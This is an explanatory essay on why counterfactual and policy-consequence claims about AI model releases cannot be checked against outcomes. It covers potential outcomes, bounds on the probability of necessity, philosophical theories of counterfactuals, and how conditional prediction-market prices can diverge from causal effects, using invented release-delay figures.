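# Counterfactual and policy-consequence claims that never resolve in AI oversight

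## Which claims never resolve, and why does AI oversight need them?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does or recommends, and using the results to decide whether to train it further, release it or follow its advice. People do this, often with help from other AI systems. Much of the work depends on knowing what would happen if we acted differently. For example, a developer about to release a model wants to know whether waiting would prevent an accident, and a hospital whose software recommends one drug wants to know how the patient would do on another.

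If the developer releases the model on schedule and nothing goes wrong, we learn how that release turned out but not how a delayed release would have turned out. The comparison between the two, which the overseer cared about, can therefore never be resolved.

An *unresolved claim* is a claim that no later observation will show to be true or false. Many are *counterfactuals*, claims about what would have happened had something been different. Others start out as *policy-consequence claims*, which compare what would happen under one possible action with what would happen under another. Once someone has chosen, at least half of that comparison is about an action nobody took.

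Philosophers dispute whether an unresolved counterfactual has a true answer, but the practical difficulty arises either way. Forecasters earn trust through a record that other people can check, and developers can train an AI system to forecast by rewarding answers that turn out to be right. If a claim never resolves, people can't check the forecast against an outcome, and developers can't tell which answers to reward.

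### Failed conditions, rejected options and past events

Claims end up unresolved by different routes, and the route affects what an overseer can do about it.

The simplest case is a *conditional forecast*, which predicts an outcome given that some condition holds and is void if the condition fails. The forecasting website Metaculus poses these questions in pairs. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives an example in which forecasters put the chance of a fall in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the search market, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing stays below 5%, Metaculus scores the 44% forecast as usual and leaves the 56% forecast unscored, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

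The problem is worse when the condition is a decision that the forecasts influence. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe a company that has developed two product lines, can put only one into production, and asks experts how each would do. Once the company chooses, forecasts about the other line can't be checked. An expert who favours one line can therefore predict disaster for its rival at little risk, because if the company believes the prediction, it drops the rival and nobody tests it. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that experts with interests of their own can manipulate a company that simply collects forecasts and takes the best-looking option. In the Bing case, the forecasters had no say over which condition would fail.

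A third kind of claim concerns whether a known event would have happened under a different decision. For example, a model is released on schedule, an incident follows, and an investigator wants to know whether a delay would have prevented it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, separate this sort of question from a question about what an action does in general. The known facts of a case can change the answer, as an example they borrow shows. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. In general, heads and tails are equally likely to win. But given that you guessed heads and lost, the coin must have come up tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

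The coin example has an easy answer only because everyone accepts that the guess does not influence the coin. An investigator of an AI incident cannot assume the same independence, because the users, the attackers and the model itself might all have been different if the developer had waited.

None of this applies to a forecast that is merely slow to resolve. "This model will cause a serious incident within ten years of its release" is awkward to score, and the forecaster may have left the field by then, but there is a date on which someone can score it. Wang and Pfeiffer mention slow outcomes as one reason to want a way of paying forecasters without waiting for the outcome, so the same remedies may work in both situations. However, only with slow forecasts can someone eventually check whether the remedy worked, because claims that never resolve have no *ground truth*, an independently known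 correct answer, to check it against.

### Potential outcomes and the missing column

Statisticians have a notation that shows what is missing. They assign each unit of study (a patient, a pupil, a model release) two *potential outcomes*, one if the unit gets the treatment and one if it does not. The treatment's effect on that unit is the difference between the two.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) illustrates causal effects with two patients. Zeus receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If we knew by divine revelation that he would have been alive without it, we could conclude that the transplant killed him. Hera also receives a transplant, but she lives. If we knew that she would have lived without it too, we could conclude that it had no effect on her survival. Without revelation, we know only that both patients received new hearts, and that Zeus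 died and Hera lived.

The table below does the same for four imaginary releases of AI models, where the treatment is a delay.

| Release | What the developer did | Incident if delayed? | Incident if not delayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delayed | No | *not observed* |
| B | Did not delay | *not observed* | Yes |
| C | Did not delay | *not observed* | No |
| D | Delayed | Yes | *not observed* |

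Every row has a gap in the column for the option the developer turned down, and more data will only add more rows with gaps. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference": nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the treatment's effect on that unit. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can see her test score at the end of that year, but not the score she would have had after a year of the standard programme.

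Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that different units, or the same unit at different moments, are alike. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed dark, because it was dark a second ago and nothing else has changed. This assumption works for a lamp, but a developer cannot release a model, note the result, and then undo the release and try a delay in an unchanged world.

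The other way is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit. If the developer picks at random which releases to delay, both the delayed and undelayed groups represent releases in general, so the difference between their outcome rates estimates the average effect of delay. Much of medicine relies on this method. But an average can hide large effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins describe a family of twenty in which ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if no one did. The average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Holland notes that the average effect may be irrelevant to the one unit you care about, however carefully you estimate it. Overseers of AI systems usually care about one unit, the release in front of them, and they have few earlier releases to average over.

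Both approaches also assume that the alternative is well defined. Hernán and Robins point out that if Zeus would survive under one surgeon and die under another, "the effect of a transplant on Zeus" has no single value. "Delay" is at least as ambiguous. Engineers could spend a month's delay repairing a fault, or they could leave the model untouched. These are different treatments, so nobody can assess an overseer's claim about delay until the overseer specifies which one it refers to.

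### An invented example: delaying a release

The rest of the discussion needs numbers, and the following ones are invented. They describe no real developer or model.

Suppose a developer tests each model before release and then decides whether to delay it. Every delay has the same length, and the developer uses it for the same work. The tests find a serious problem in 30% of releases. When they find one, an incident follows 30% of delayed releases and 50% of undelayed ones. When they don't, the rates are 2% and 5%. The test result is the only thing that influences both the decision and the chance of an incident.

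An overseer might first want to compare two blanket policies, delaying every release and delaying none. For each policy she takes the incident rate with a problem and the rate without one, and weights them by how common the two situations are:

- Delay every release: 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.104, or 10.4%.
- Delay no release: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.185, or 18.5%.

| | Share of releases | Incident rate with delay | Incident rate without delay |
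|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| No serious problem | 70% | 2% | 5% |
| All releases | 100% | 10.4% | 18.5% |

So delay cuts the incident rate by 8.1 percentage points on average. Most of the benefit comes from the releases with a problem, where it cuts the rate by 20 points, compared with 3 for the rest.

10.4% and 18.5% are *causal probabilities*. A causal probability, written P(Y | do(X)), is how likely Y is if an intervention brings about X. Here the intervention is a rule that imposes a delay whatever the tests find. A *conditional probability*, written P(Y | X), is how likely Y is among cases where X is observed, here the releases that the developer chose to delay.

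The two differ when there is a *confounder*, something that influences both the decision and the outcome. Wang and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and would also have found work more easily without the programme, so the employment rate among those who enrolled makes the programme look more effective than it is. In the release example, the confounder is the serious problem, which can prompt a delay and also makes an incident more likely. The sums above don't use the share of releases that the developer actually delays. When that share is included, the observed rates can even make delay look harmful.

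The rates in the example also leave much uncertain about a single past event. Of 100 releases with a serious problem that the developer did not delay, about 50 led to an incident. If the developer had delayed all 100, about 30 would have. If those 30 are all among the 50, a delay would have prevented 20 of the 50 incidents, or 40%. If the two groups do not overlap, a delay would have prevented all 50 incidents and caused 30 others, in releases that went smoothly without it. A randomised experiment of any size would yield the same 50% and 30% in either case.

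Wang and colleagues write that such questions depend on a link between the two potential outcomes that nobody can recover from observed data, "even in randomized controlled experiments". An investigator who knows every rate in the table can therefore say only that the chance that a delay would have prevented a given incident is between 40% and 100%. She has to make an assumption to narrow that range. If she assumes that a delay never causes an incident, the answer is 40%, but no experiment on these outcomes will confirm that assumption.

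Claims about rejected options are somewhat easier to assess, because other releases, if they are similar enough, provide evidence about what a delay would do on average. But scoring a forecast about the option rejected this time would require knowing that option's outcome, which other releases cannot provide.

### Why the matter is pressing

AI systems increasingly recommend actions as well as answer questions, and people who follow a recommendation usually never try the alternative. For example, a company might ask a system whether to interview a candidate named Eve. If the system advises against it and the company agrees, Eve goes elsewhere, and the company never learns whether she would have been its best hire. If the system had wrongly recommended her, the company would have discovered the mistake at the interview or soon after. The feedback therefore exposes wrong recommendations more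 often than wrong rejections, and a system that learns from it may learn to make mistakes that nobody sees. The stakes are higher when the advice concerns the release of a powerful model, and AI developers already rely on claims of this kind.

The usual tool for keeping a forecaster honest is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives him the best expected score when he reports the probability he believes. One common version penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of an incident expects a penalty of 0.21 if he reports 30% and 0.25 if he reports 10%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the reward as S(P, x), where P is the forecast and x is the event that materialises. A forecast about a rejected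 option cannot be scored this way because there is no x.

*Debate*, an oversight method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, does not need an outcome to run. Two AI systems take turns making short statements for opposing answers in a zero-sum game, and a weaker *judge*, either a human or a model, picks the winner. The question about Eve comes from this paper, and Irving and his colleagues intend the method for proposed actions as well as questions of fact. They hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They also concede that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin, and they would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified.

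## Does an unresolved counterfactual have a true answer?

A tossed coin hidden under a cup has landed heads or tails even if nobody ever looks, but philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. The same doubt applies to an overseer's counterfactual questions. If "a delay would have prevented this incident" is either true or false, an overseer who cannot check it only lacks information. If there is no such fact, no amount of information will help her, and an AI system that confidently answers yes or no is making a mistake either way.

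### The coin nobody tossed

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed two of the best-known theories of counterfactuals. Both theories rank *possible worlds*, complete ways that things might have been, by how close they are to the actual world. On both theories, "If X had happened, Y would have happened" is true if Y happens in the closest worlds where X does. Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025) quotes the opening example of Lewis's 1973 book of the same name, that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. Lewis took this to mean that kangaroos topple over in any situation where they have no tails and that otherwise resembles ours as closely as possible.

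The *Supplement to Counterfactuals* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two men disagreed about whether worlds can tie for closest. In Stalnaker's theory, only one world is the closest in which someone tosses the coin, and in that world it either lands heads or does not. So either the coin would have landed heads or it would not have. Philosophers call this principle *conditional excluded middle*. But Stalnaker did not think that anything about the coin determines which claim is right. In later work he allowed that neither claim need be definitely true, even though it is definitely true that one or the other holds.

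Lewis allowed several possible worlds to tie as the closest to the actual one. If a coin was never tossed, the closest worlds in which it was tossed include some where it lands heads and some where it lands tails. "It would have landed heads" is then false, because it fails in some of those worlds, and "it would have landed tails" is false for the same reason. Similarly, an overseer could ask whether a delay would have prevented an incident, then ask whether the incident would have happened despite a delay, and correctly be told "no" both times.

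Hájek goes much further in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. Schwarz explains Hájek's argument with a coin in *Kocurek on chance and would*. If someone flipped the coin, there would be a chance of tails, so it could land tails. But if it could land tails, it is wrong to say that it *would* land heads. The argument applies whenever there is any chance of a different result, however small, and physics leaves a minute chance of something bizarre in almost any situation. By this argument, even the claim that a glass would have fallen if you had let go of it is false. Boylan writes in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism* that few philosophers accept this conclusion, but he calls the argument simple and powerful.

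Critics have attacked both steps of the argument. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, denies that "it might not" contradicts "it would", and appeals to how confident people are in such claims. Someone asked how confident she is that the untossed coin would have landed heads will probably say 50%. If Lewis and Hájek were right that the claim is false, she should say zero. Schwarz reports that Kocurek found a problem with the move from "there would be a chance" to "it could" when the "if" clause contains more detail. For example, if someone had flipped the coin and it had landed heads, it would have had a chance of landing tails, but it could not have landed tails as well.

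Leitgeb (2012) offers a way to save everyday counterfactuals by counting "if the match were struck, it would light" as true, or approximately true, when the match has a very high chance of lighting if struck. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, extends the *suppositional* view to counterfactuals. On this view, we judge a conditional by supposing the "if" part and asking how likely the rest is. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, criticises both accounts and finds it surprising that probability has a special role in the meaning of conditionals when it apparently has none in other parts of language.

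Leitgeb's proposal works for the match but gives an overseer little help. In the invented release example, 30% of delayed releases with a serious problem still lead to an incident. If that 30% is a real chance, like the coin's, then none of Lewis, Hájek and Leitgeb would call it true that a delay would have prevented a given incident. But details that nobody recorded, such as which attacker was looking for which flaw, might settle every case, so that the 30% only measures our ignorance of them. There would then be a definite answer, but an overseer who sees only the incident rates cannot tell which situation she is in.

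### Should such claims influence decisions?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) that decisions should not rely on quantities that no experiment could test. In a reply printed with the paper, *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2000) quotes Dawid's complaint that we can never observe counterfactual quantities or test our assumptions about them, "even though our conclusions may be sensitive to these assumptions."

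*A Review of Causal Inference* (Liu, 2008) works through an example of Dawid's in which three analysts study a treatment. They agree about the average response with and without it, and about how much patients' responses vary, but they disagree about how a patient's response to the treatment relates to the response the same patient would have had without it. One thinks the two are unrelated, another thinks the treatment changes everyone's response by the same amount, and the third takes a position halfway between. No data could show who is right, because nobody sees both responses in one patient. Yet the analysts reach different conclusions about how much the effect varies from patient to patient. Dawid held that models which no observation can distinguish should lead to the same conclusions, a principle he called Jeffreys's Law. He also objected to treating each response as a fixed attribute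 of the patient that is already there to be uncovered, which he called "fatalism."

He proposed asking which treatment to give the next patient and choosing the one with the smaller expected loss. For the release, a developer would compare the chance of an incident without a delay (18.5%) and with one (10.4%). If every incident causes the same loss, a delay is worthwhile when the loss from delaying is less than 8.1% of the loss from an incident. All three analysts would agree on this calculation, which doesn't require the missing column.

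Casella and Schwartz, whom Liu quotes, objected that Dawid relied on logical positivism, which philosophers had long since abandoned. Logical positivism holds that a meaningful claim must be either a matter of logic or testable by observation. Dawid answered that he hoped people would judge his arguments on their merits, not on whether they were fashionable. A later review, *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, records that Cox thought Dawid had gone much too far, while Shafer thought he had been too mild.

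Pearl's reply was the most direct. If a conclusion about a counterfactual has no practical consequences, he argued, then a wrong assumption behind it does no harm. If it does have consequences, they provide a way to test it. He applied this to two questions that Dawid had used:

- I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?
- My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?

Dawid accepted that the second question matters but considered it untestable. Pearl said that a question can't both matter and be untestable. He read the question as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person with the next headache, which an experimenter can check by following people through many headaches.

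This test depends on the person staying the same between headaches. Tian and Pearl acknowledge this in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, from work dating to 2000). They consider the assumption reasonable for physical devices and for patients, but less so for economic systems, where outside forces change quickly. AI releases seem more like economic systems than like patients, because users and attackers change from month to month, and a developer who repairs a model after an incident then has a different model. So Pearl's answer to Dawid is weakest in the cases that interest an overseer.

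Pearl also argued that most practical decisions depend on what has already happened in the case at hand. Tian and Pearl imagine a patient, Mr B, who has survived an illness without a certain drug and is thinking of starting it. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of those given the drug died, and among patients who chose it for themselves, 0.2% died. Neither figure is Mr B's risk, because his survival so far is evidence about how he would react. Together, the two studies show only that his risk is between 0.2% and 3.1%, but Tian and Pearl add in a footnote that a trial on patients like Mr B would measure it. So Dawid's kind of question can be enough to guide a future decision if it is about a narrow enough group.

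Blame is harder to handle this way. Dawid (2014) recalls arguing in 2000 that some counterfactual reasoning appears unavoidable when we ask what caused a known outcome, as courts do when they assign responsibility. He thought people had underestimated how hard it is to do properly. Whether a developer's haste caused an incident is a question of this kind for an investigator.

Greenland (2005), in *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"*, considered Dawid a moderate whose methods had the same structure as counterfactual ones, and therefore saw the dispute over counterfactuals as mostly about labels and emphasis. The disagreement is still sharp in personalised medicine, where *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls an approach to treatment decisions proposed by Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

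### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and the release example has a question at each:

- **Association:** how often do incidents follow the releases that the developer chose to delay?
- **Intervention:** how often would incidents follow if a rule delayed every release?
- **Counterfactual:** this release went ahead on schedule and an incident followed. Would there have been one if the developer had delayed it?

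The questions about aspirin fall on the upper two levels. "Will it help?" is about an intervention, and "Is it because I took it?" is a counterfactual.

Data from one level generally do not determine the answers at a higher one. Elias Bareinboim and his co-authors proved that for almost every causal model, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost every", there is another that agrees with it about everything at the lower level but disagrees about something at the higher one. Answering a higher-level question from lower-level data therefore requires an added assumption about how the system works. Confounding explains the gap between association and intervention, but the gap between intervention and counterfactual remains even without confounding.

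### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose the developer runs a perfect randomised trial, so large that sampling error is negligible. Incidents follow 18.5% of undelayed releases and 10.4% of delayed ones. An investigator picks one incident from the undelayed group and asks for the probability that a delay would have prevented it. Tian and Pearl call this the *probability of necessity*, or PN.

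If each release has a definite outcome under both options, there are four kinds of release. The table shows two ways of dividing 1,000 releases among them.

| Kind of release | If delay never causes an incident | If delay causes as many as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Incident either way | 104 | 0 |
| Incident only without delay | 81 | 185 |
| Incident only with delay | 0 | 104 |
| No incident either way | 815 | 711 |

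In both columns, releasing everything on schedule leads to 185 incidents and delaying everything leads to 104. But in the first column a delay would have prevented 81 of the 185, or 44%, and in the second it would have prevented all of them. Every division that fits the trial's results gives a share between 44% and 100%.

Tian and Pearl give the general formula. Write *p* for the incident rate without delay and *q* for the rate with it. If delay lowers the rate, then:

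(*p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

Here the lower limit is 0.081 / 0.185, or 44%. If delay does not lower the rate, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is 0.185 / 0.185, or 100%, because its numerator is the smaller of 0.185 and 0.896. Tian and Pearl show that the limits are *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow them without adding assumptions.

More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the columns, as with the range of 40% to 100% for releases with a serious problem. The columns differ only in how often the two outcomes occur together. Each release in the trial adds evidence about *p* or about *q*, but none shows how often that happens.

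This could matter in court. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a harm only if exposure more than doubled its rate, because PN must then be above 50%. Releasing without delay multiplies the incident rate by about 1.8, which falls short of that test. But PN could still be well above 50%, so the trial does not show that the delay probably made no difference.

Even the range from 44% to 100% applies only if the incident comes from a release in the trial or one comparable to those in it. If the developer instead chose not to delay after seeing the test results, the release may differ from those in the trial, and PN could be anywhere from 0% to 100% based on the trial alone.

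### What can narrow the range

Records of what people chose for themselves can help when combined with a trial. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over the drug that Mr B was considering. In the trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 died without it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients chose the drug and 2 died, while 1,000 others avoided it and 28 died. The drug looks almost harmless from the trial alone, but the trial's death rate without the drug implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients outside the trial would have died if none had taken it. The patients who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so neither of the two users who died would have died without it, and PN is 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the figures, and real data will rarely give such a definite answer.

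The assumption that a delay never causes an incident also narrows the range to a single value, 44%, for a case from the trial. Pearl points out that data can refute this assumption, even though no experiment can confirm it. If delays never cause incidents, delaying only some releases can't produce a lower incident rate than delaying them all. A developer who delays only some releases and has an incident rate of 9%, below the 10.4% for delaying everything, has therefore shown that some of the other delays would have caused incidents.

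Information about the individual releases can also tighten the limits. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) divides the cases into groups, calculates the limits within each group and combines them. Dividing the releases by whether the tests found a serious problem leaves the overall lower limit at 44%, because delay reduces incidents in both groups. But suppose that for half of all releases the model's weaknesses have leaked, so that a delay gives attackers time to prepare. The incident rate in that half is 7% without delay and 15.8% with it, while in the other half it is 30% without delay and 5% with it. The overall rates are still 18.5% and 10.4%, but delay must prevent at least 25 incidents per 100 releases in the second half, or 12.5 per 100 overall, which raises the lower limit to 12.5 / 18.5, or 68%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal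 Diagrams* (2026) shows how even incomplete knowledge of which factors influence which can tighten the limits.

### Asking for a chance instead of a yes or no

An overseer can often avoid these difficulties by changing the question, for example from "Would a delay have prevented this incident?" to "If a release has a serious problem and the developer delays it for a month to fix the problem, what is the chance of an incident?" In the invented example, the answer is 30%, compared with 50% without the delay. Philosophers who disagree about how the untossed coin would have landed can still agree that it would have had a 50% chance of heads. Dawid can also accept the new question, because it is about what to do next and a randomised trial could estimate the answer.

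Stating the length and purpose of the delay also avoids the problem of unspecific "if" clauses, which Hájek (2025) raises for theories based on similarity. The overseer must also state which releases she means. Without delay, the chance of an incident is 18.5% for releases in general and 50% for those with a serious problem, so an AI system could give the correct figure for a group she didn't mean.

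An investigator who has to assign blame can't make this substitution, because she needs to know about one past release. She can still ask for a range and the assumptions behind it.

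## Why does a conditional forecast not say what an action would cause?

An overseer could ask for two conditional forecasts, one of the chance of an incident if the developer delays a release and one of the chance if the developer does not.

Even a perfectly accurate pair of forecasts can favour the wrong option. The forecast about delay predicts what happens in cases where the developer chooses to delay, and the developer's reasons for delaying may also affect the outcome.

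### What the price of a called-off bet means

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. If a contract pays $1 when an incident occurs and nothing otherwise, a price of 13 cents means the traders collectively put the chance of an incident at about 13%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* that the form of a contract determines whether its price reveals a probability, a mean or a median. A conditional contract also refunds everyone's money if the condition fails, which further changes what the price means.

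Suppose a contract on an incident after a delay costs 20 cents. It can end in three ways:

- The developer delays and an incident follows. The buyer receives $1 and gains 80 cents.
- The developer delays and there is no incident. The buyer loses 20 cents.
- The developer does not delay. The buyer gets the 20 cents back.

The last case makes no difference to whether the contract is worth buying. If X is the delay, Y is the incident and *c* is the price, the buyer's expected gain is:

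P(X) × [P(Y | X) − *c*]

Expected profit is zero when the price *c* equals P(Y | X). Traders who care only about their average profit will buy below that price and sell above it, so the price should settle at the conditional probability. The chance of a delay, P(X), affects their expected profit but not their break-even price.

A *decision market* is a set of such markets, one for each option, that people use to advise on or make a decision. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) gives the general rule, which is to run a market for each of *m* options, choose one option, and cancel all trades in the other *m* − 1 markets.

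The economist Robin Hanson derives the same price another way in *Conditional Markets*, his slides for a 2002 talk. He splits a dollar into "$1 if the troops move" and "$1 if they do not", then splits each part according to whether there is a war. The rate at which traders swap "$1 if the troops move and there is a war" for "$1 if the troops move" is the probability of war given a troop movement.

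### An accurate forecast that recommends the wrong option

The invented release example now needs one more fact, which is how often the developer delays. Suppose it delays 90% of releases with a serious problem and 10% of those without. The incident rates are the same as before, so 10,000 releases would turn out like this:

| Test result and decision | Releases | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Problem, delayed | 2,700 | 810 |
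| Problem, not delayed | 300 | 150 |
| No problem, delayed | 700 | 14 |
| No problem, not delayed | 6,300 | 315 |

Incidents follow 824 of the 3,400 delayed releases (24.2%) and 465 of the 6,600 undelayed ones (7.0%). Traders who know these rates but have not seen the test result for the next release will pay about 24 cents for the contract on delay and 7 cents for the contract on no delay.

| | Delay | No delay |
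|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability of an incident | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| Causal probability of an incident | 10.4% | 18.5% |

An overseer who reads the first row as advice will tell the developer to stop delaying releases. The incident rate will then rise from 12.9%, the average under the developer's current practice, to 18.5%. If she had told the developer to delay every release, the rate would have fallen to 10.4%.

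The forecast is accurate, since incidents follow 24.2% of delays over many releases. But 79% of delayed releases have a serious problem, compared with 5% of undelayed ones, so the prices mostly reflect which releases the developer was worried about.

Traders who understand this can't profit by correcting it. Suppose a trader knows that a rule imposing delay would lead to incidents only 10.4% of the time, so he sells the contract on delay for 15 cents. When the developer does delay, he pays out an average of 24.2 cents and loses about 9 cents per contract. He loses money despite being right about the rule's effect, because the payout depends on how often incidents occur when the developer actually delays.

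### Other reasons why the two probabilities differ

In the release example, the serious problem is a confounder that makes the two probabilities differ. The blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) describes another way for a conditional price to mislead, called *reverse causation*. Suppose traders think that carbon emissions are more likely to rise if a climate treaty becomes law. They may believe that the treaty would raise emissions, or that rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding a treaty that has no effect on emissions. Similarly, an incident during a limited trial of a model could lead the developer to delay the full release. A contract on "an incident this year, given a delay" would then count an incident that caused the delay.

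The decision may also reveal something the decision maker knows and the traders do not. Dynomight imagines a blogger who lets banned commenters apply for reinstatement, and a market on whether he would reinstate each applicant if he read the application. If an assistant forwards only the applications with at least an 80% chance of success, traders should price every application at 80% or more, however bad it looks, because they get their money back if the assistant does not forward it.

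The prices in the release example are distorted because the developer's decision depends on a test result that the prices don't yet reflect. If the developer published the result before trading began, and it showed a serious problem, the prices would move to 30 cents with a delay and 50 cents without one. Those are the causal probabilities for a release with a problem, and they favour delay.

A decision can reveal what the decision-maker is like, as well as what they know. A developer willing to delay a release may also monitor its models more closely afterwards, which would make delay look more useful than it is in forecasts conditional on delay.

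### An election that makes no difference

In the release example, delay has a real effect, but the prices imply the opposite one. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post by Anders_H (2015) on the forum LessWrong, gives a case in which the prices favour one option even though the decision has no effect.

He imagines American voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and wanting to avoid a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-Un. The world is in one of seven equally likely states. An attack happens in two of them, whoever is president, so the causal probability is 2/7 for both candidates. Kim loses power in three of the states, and there is no attack in any of those. The states divide as follows:

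| | Clinton would win | Bush would win |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, 1 with an attack | 2 states, 1 with an attack |
| Kim loses power | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| Chance of an attack | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Everyone in the example knows that the choice between Clinton and Bush makes no difference to the risk. Traders who price the contracts correctly would still put the risk at 33% if Clinton wins and 25% if Bush does, so voters who followed the market would elect Bush for no reason.

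Commenters found the example contrived, and one asked when people learn whether Kim has fallen. If they learn before they trade, the gap disappears, because under either candidate the risk is 1/2 if Kim is still in power and zero if he is not. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when the news comes after the trade but before the decision. Traders then have to account for what the decision implies about the news.

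He defended the artificial set-up as a basic check on any method of estimating effects. The method should give an estimate of zero when the action does nothing, and conditional prices fail that check.

### Hanson's chief executive

Hanson proposed futarchy, a form of government that adopts the policies that decision markets predict will have the best results. He has discussed this problem since at least 2002, under the name *decision selection bias*. His *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a company that may fire its chief executive.

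Hanson's figure plots the company's share value if the chief executive is dismissed against its value if he stays. Traders know only that the truth lies somewhere inside an oval, with every point equally likely. Their best estimate of both values is the centre of the oval, which Hanson calls the "true center". But the decision-maker knows the exact point and chooses the better option. Traders therefore price the dismissal contract by averaging only over the part of the oval where dismissal is better, and the contract for keeping him by averaging over the rest. These two averages give an "apparent center". In the figure, the apparent centre favours keeping the chief executive even though the true centre favours dismissing him.

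A simpler invented case shows how this can happen:

| Chance | Share value if dismissed | Share value if kept | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 4 | $60 | $40 | Dismiss |
| 1 in 4 | $90 | $100 | Keep |

On average, the shares would be worth $67.50 if the board always dismissed him and $55 if it always kept him. But the board dismisses him only when the shares would then be worth $60, and keeps him only when they would be worth $100. The market prices are therefore $60 and $100. Keeping him looks far better because the board does so when the company is thriving anyway.

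This can harm an outsider who relies on the market's prices because she can't see what the board sees, but not a board that already knows the right answer and ignores the market. An overseer of an AI developer is often in the outsider's position.

### How often would the advice be wrong?

Hanson says he designed the figure as a worst case by letting the decision depend on the exact truth and choosing an unfavourable correlation between the two values. He then draws ovals with many other correlations and concludes that the problem is "rare overall". A slide in his 2002 talk, headed "Problem Seems Uncommon", made the same point more cautiously.

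These drawings show that few of the shapes he considered reverse the advice. Finding out how often real decisions have the unfavourable shapes would require data on those decisions. The drawings also cover only reversals, and a price can badly misstate the size of an effect while still favouring the right option.

In the release example, the conditional forecast depends heavily on how the developer makes decisions. The table below keeps the same incident rates and changes only how closely those decisions follow the test results.

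| Delays with a problem / without | Incident rate given delay | Incident rate given no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 10.4% | 18.5% |
| 60% / 40% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| 70% / 30% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| 90% / 10% | 24.2% | 7.0% |

If the developer ignores the tests, the conditional rates equal the causal ones. At 60% and 40%, delay still looks better, but its apparent benefit falls from 8.1 points to 2. At about 64% and 36%, delay starts to look worse. The prices therefore become more misleading as this developer responds more sensibly to its tests.

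Hanson writes that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that market prices don't reflect. That is probably the normal case for AI releases, because a developer usually knows more about its unreleased model than outside traders do. An overseer therefore has little reason to be reassured by his claim that reversals are rare, unless the developer shares what it knows.

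### What real markets have shown

Evidence from real conditional markets is scarce and hard to interpret. The best-documented case comes from Ford, where employees traded on possible car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013, *Corporate Prediction Markets*, working paper). A contract paid out if the feature reached a set level of interest in a focus group.

Features priced below about 70 cents reached that level much less often than their prices implied. Every contract started at 50 cents, so too few people may have traded to move the price. But the pattern was much the same when only trades after the 25th, 50th or 100th were counted.

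Ford's markets on weekly car sales did much better, although they used the same software and some of the same traders. Their average squared error was 25% lower than that of the company's expert, though with so few forecasts the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The sales contracts had no condition attached, and a sales figure arrived every week.

The working paper said that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it never had to cancel trades. In the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) corrected this. Ford had since told them that customers never saw some of the features, and that it might have returned the stakes in those markets instead of letting the contracts expire at zero. If so, some apparent failures were cancelled bets. An employee who had paid 40 cents for a contract on one of those features was not necessarily too optimistic, because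 nobody found out what customers thought of it.

A later critic of futarchy conjectured that decision selection bias caused the high prices. Traders may have reasoned that if managers tested a feature, it probably had merits that the traders had missed. This is plausible, but the Ford data can't confirm it because they don't show how focus groups would have judged the features that Ford never tested. The data also cover only the first 15 days, after which Ford began paying traders according to the final market price.

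Ford acted on the market's prices. InternetNews' *Ford Taps Cloud Based Prediction Market* reported that the company had stopped developing the vacuum cleaner after trading indicated little interest in it, and counted this as a saving in time and development costs. No one knows whether drivers would have bought cars with the vacuum cleaner.

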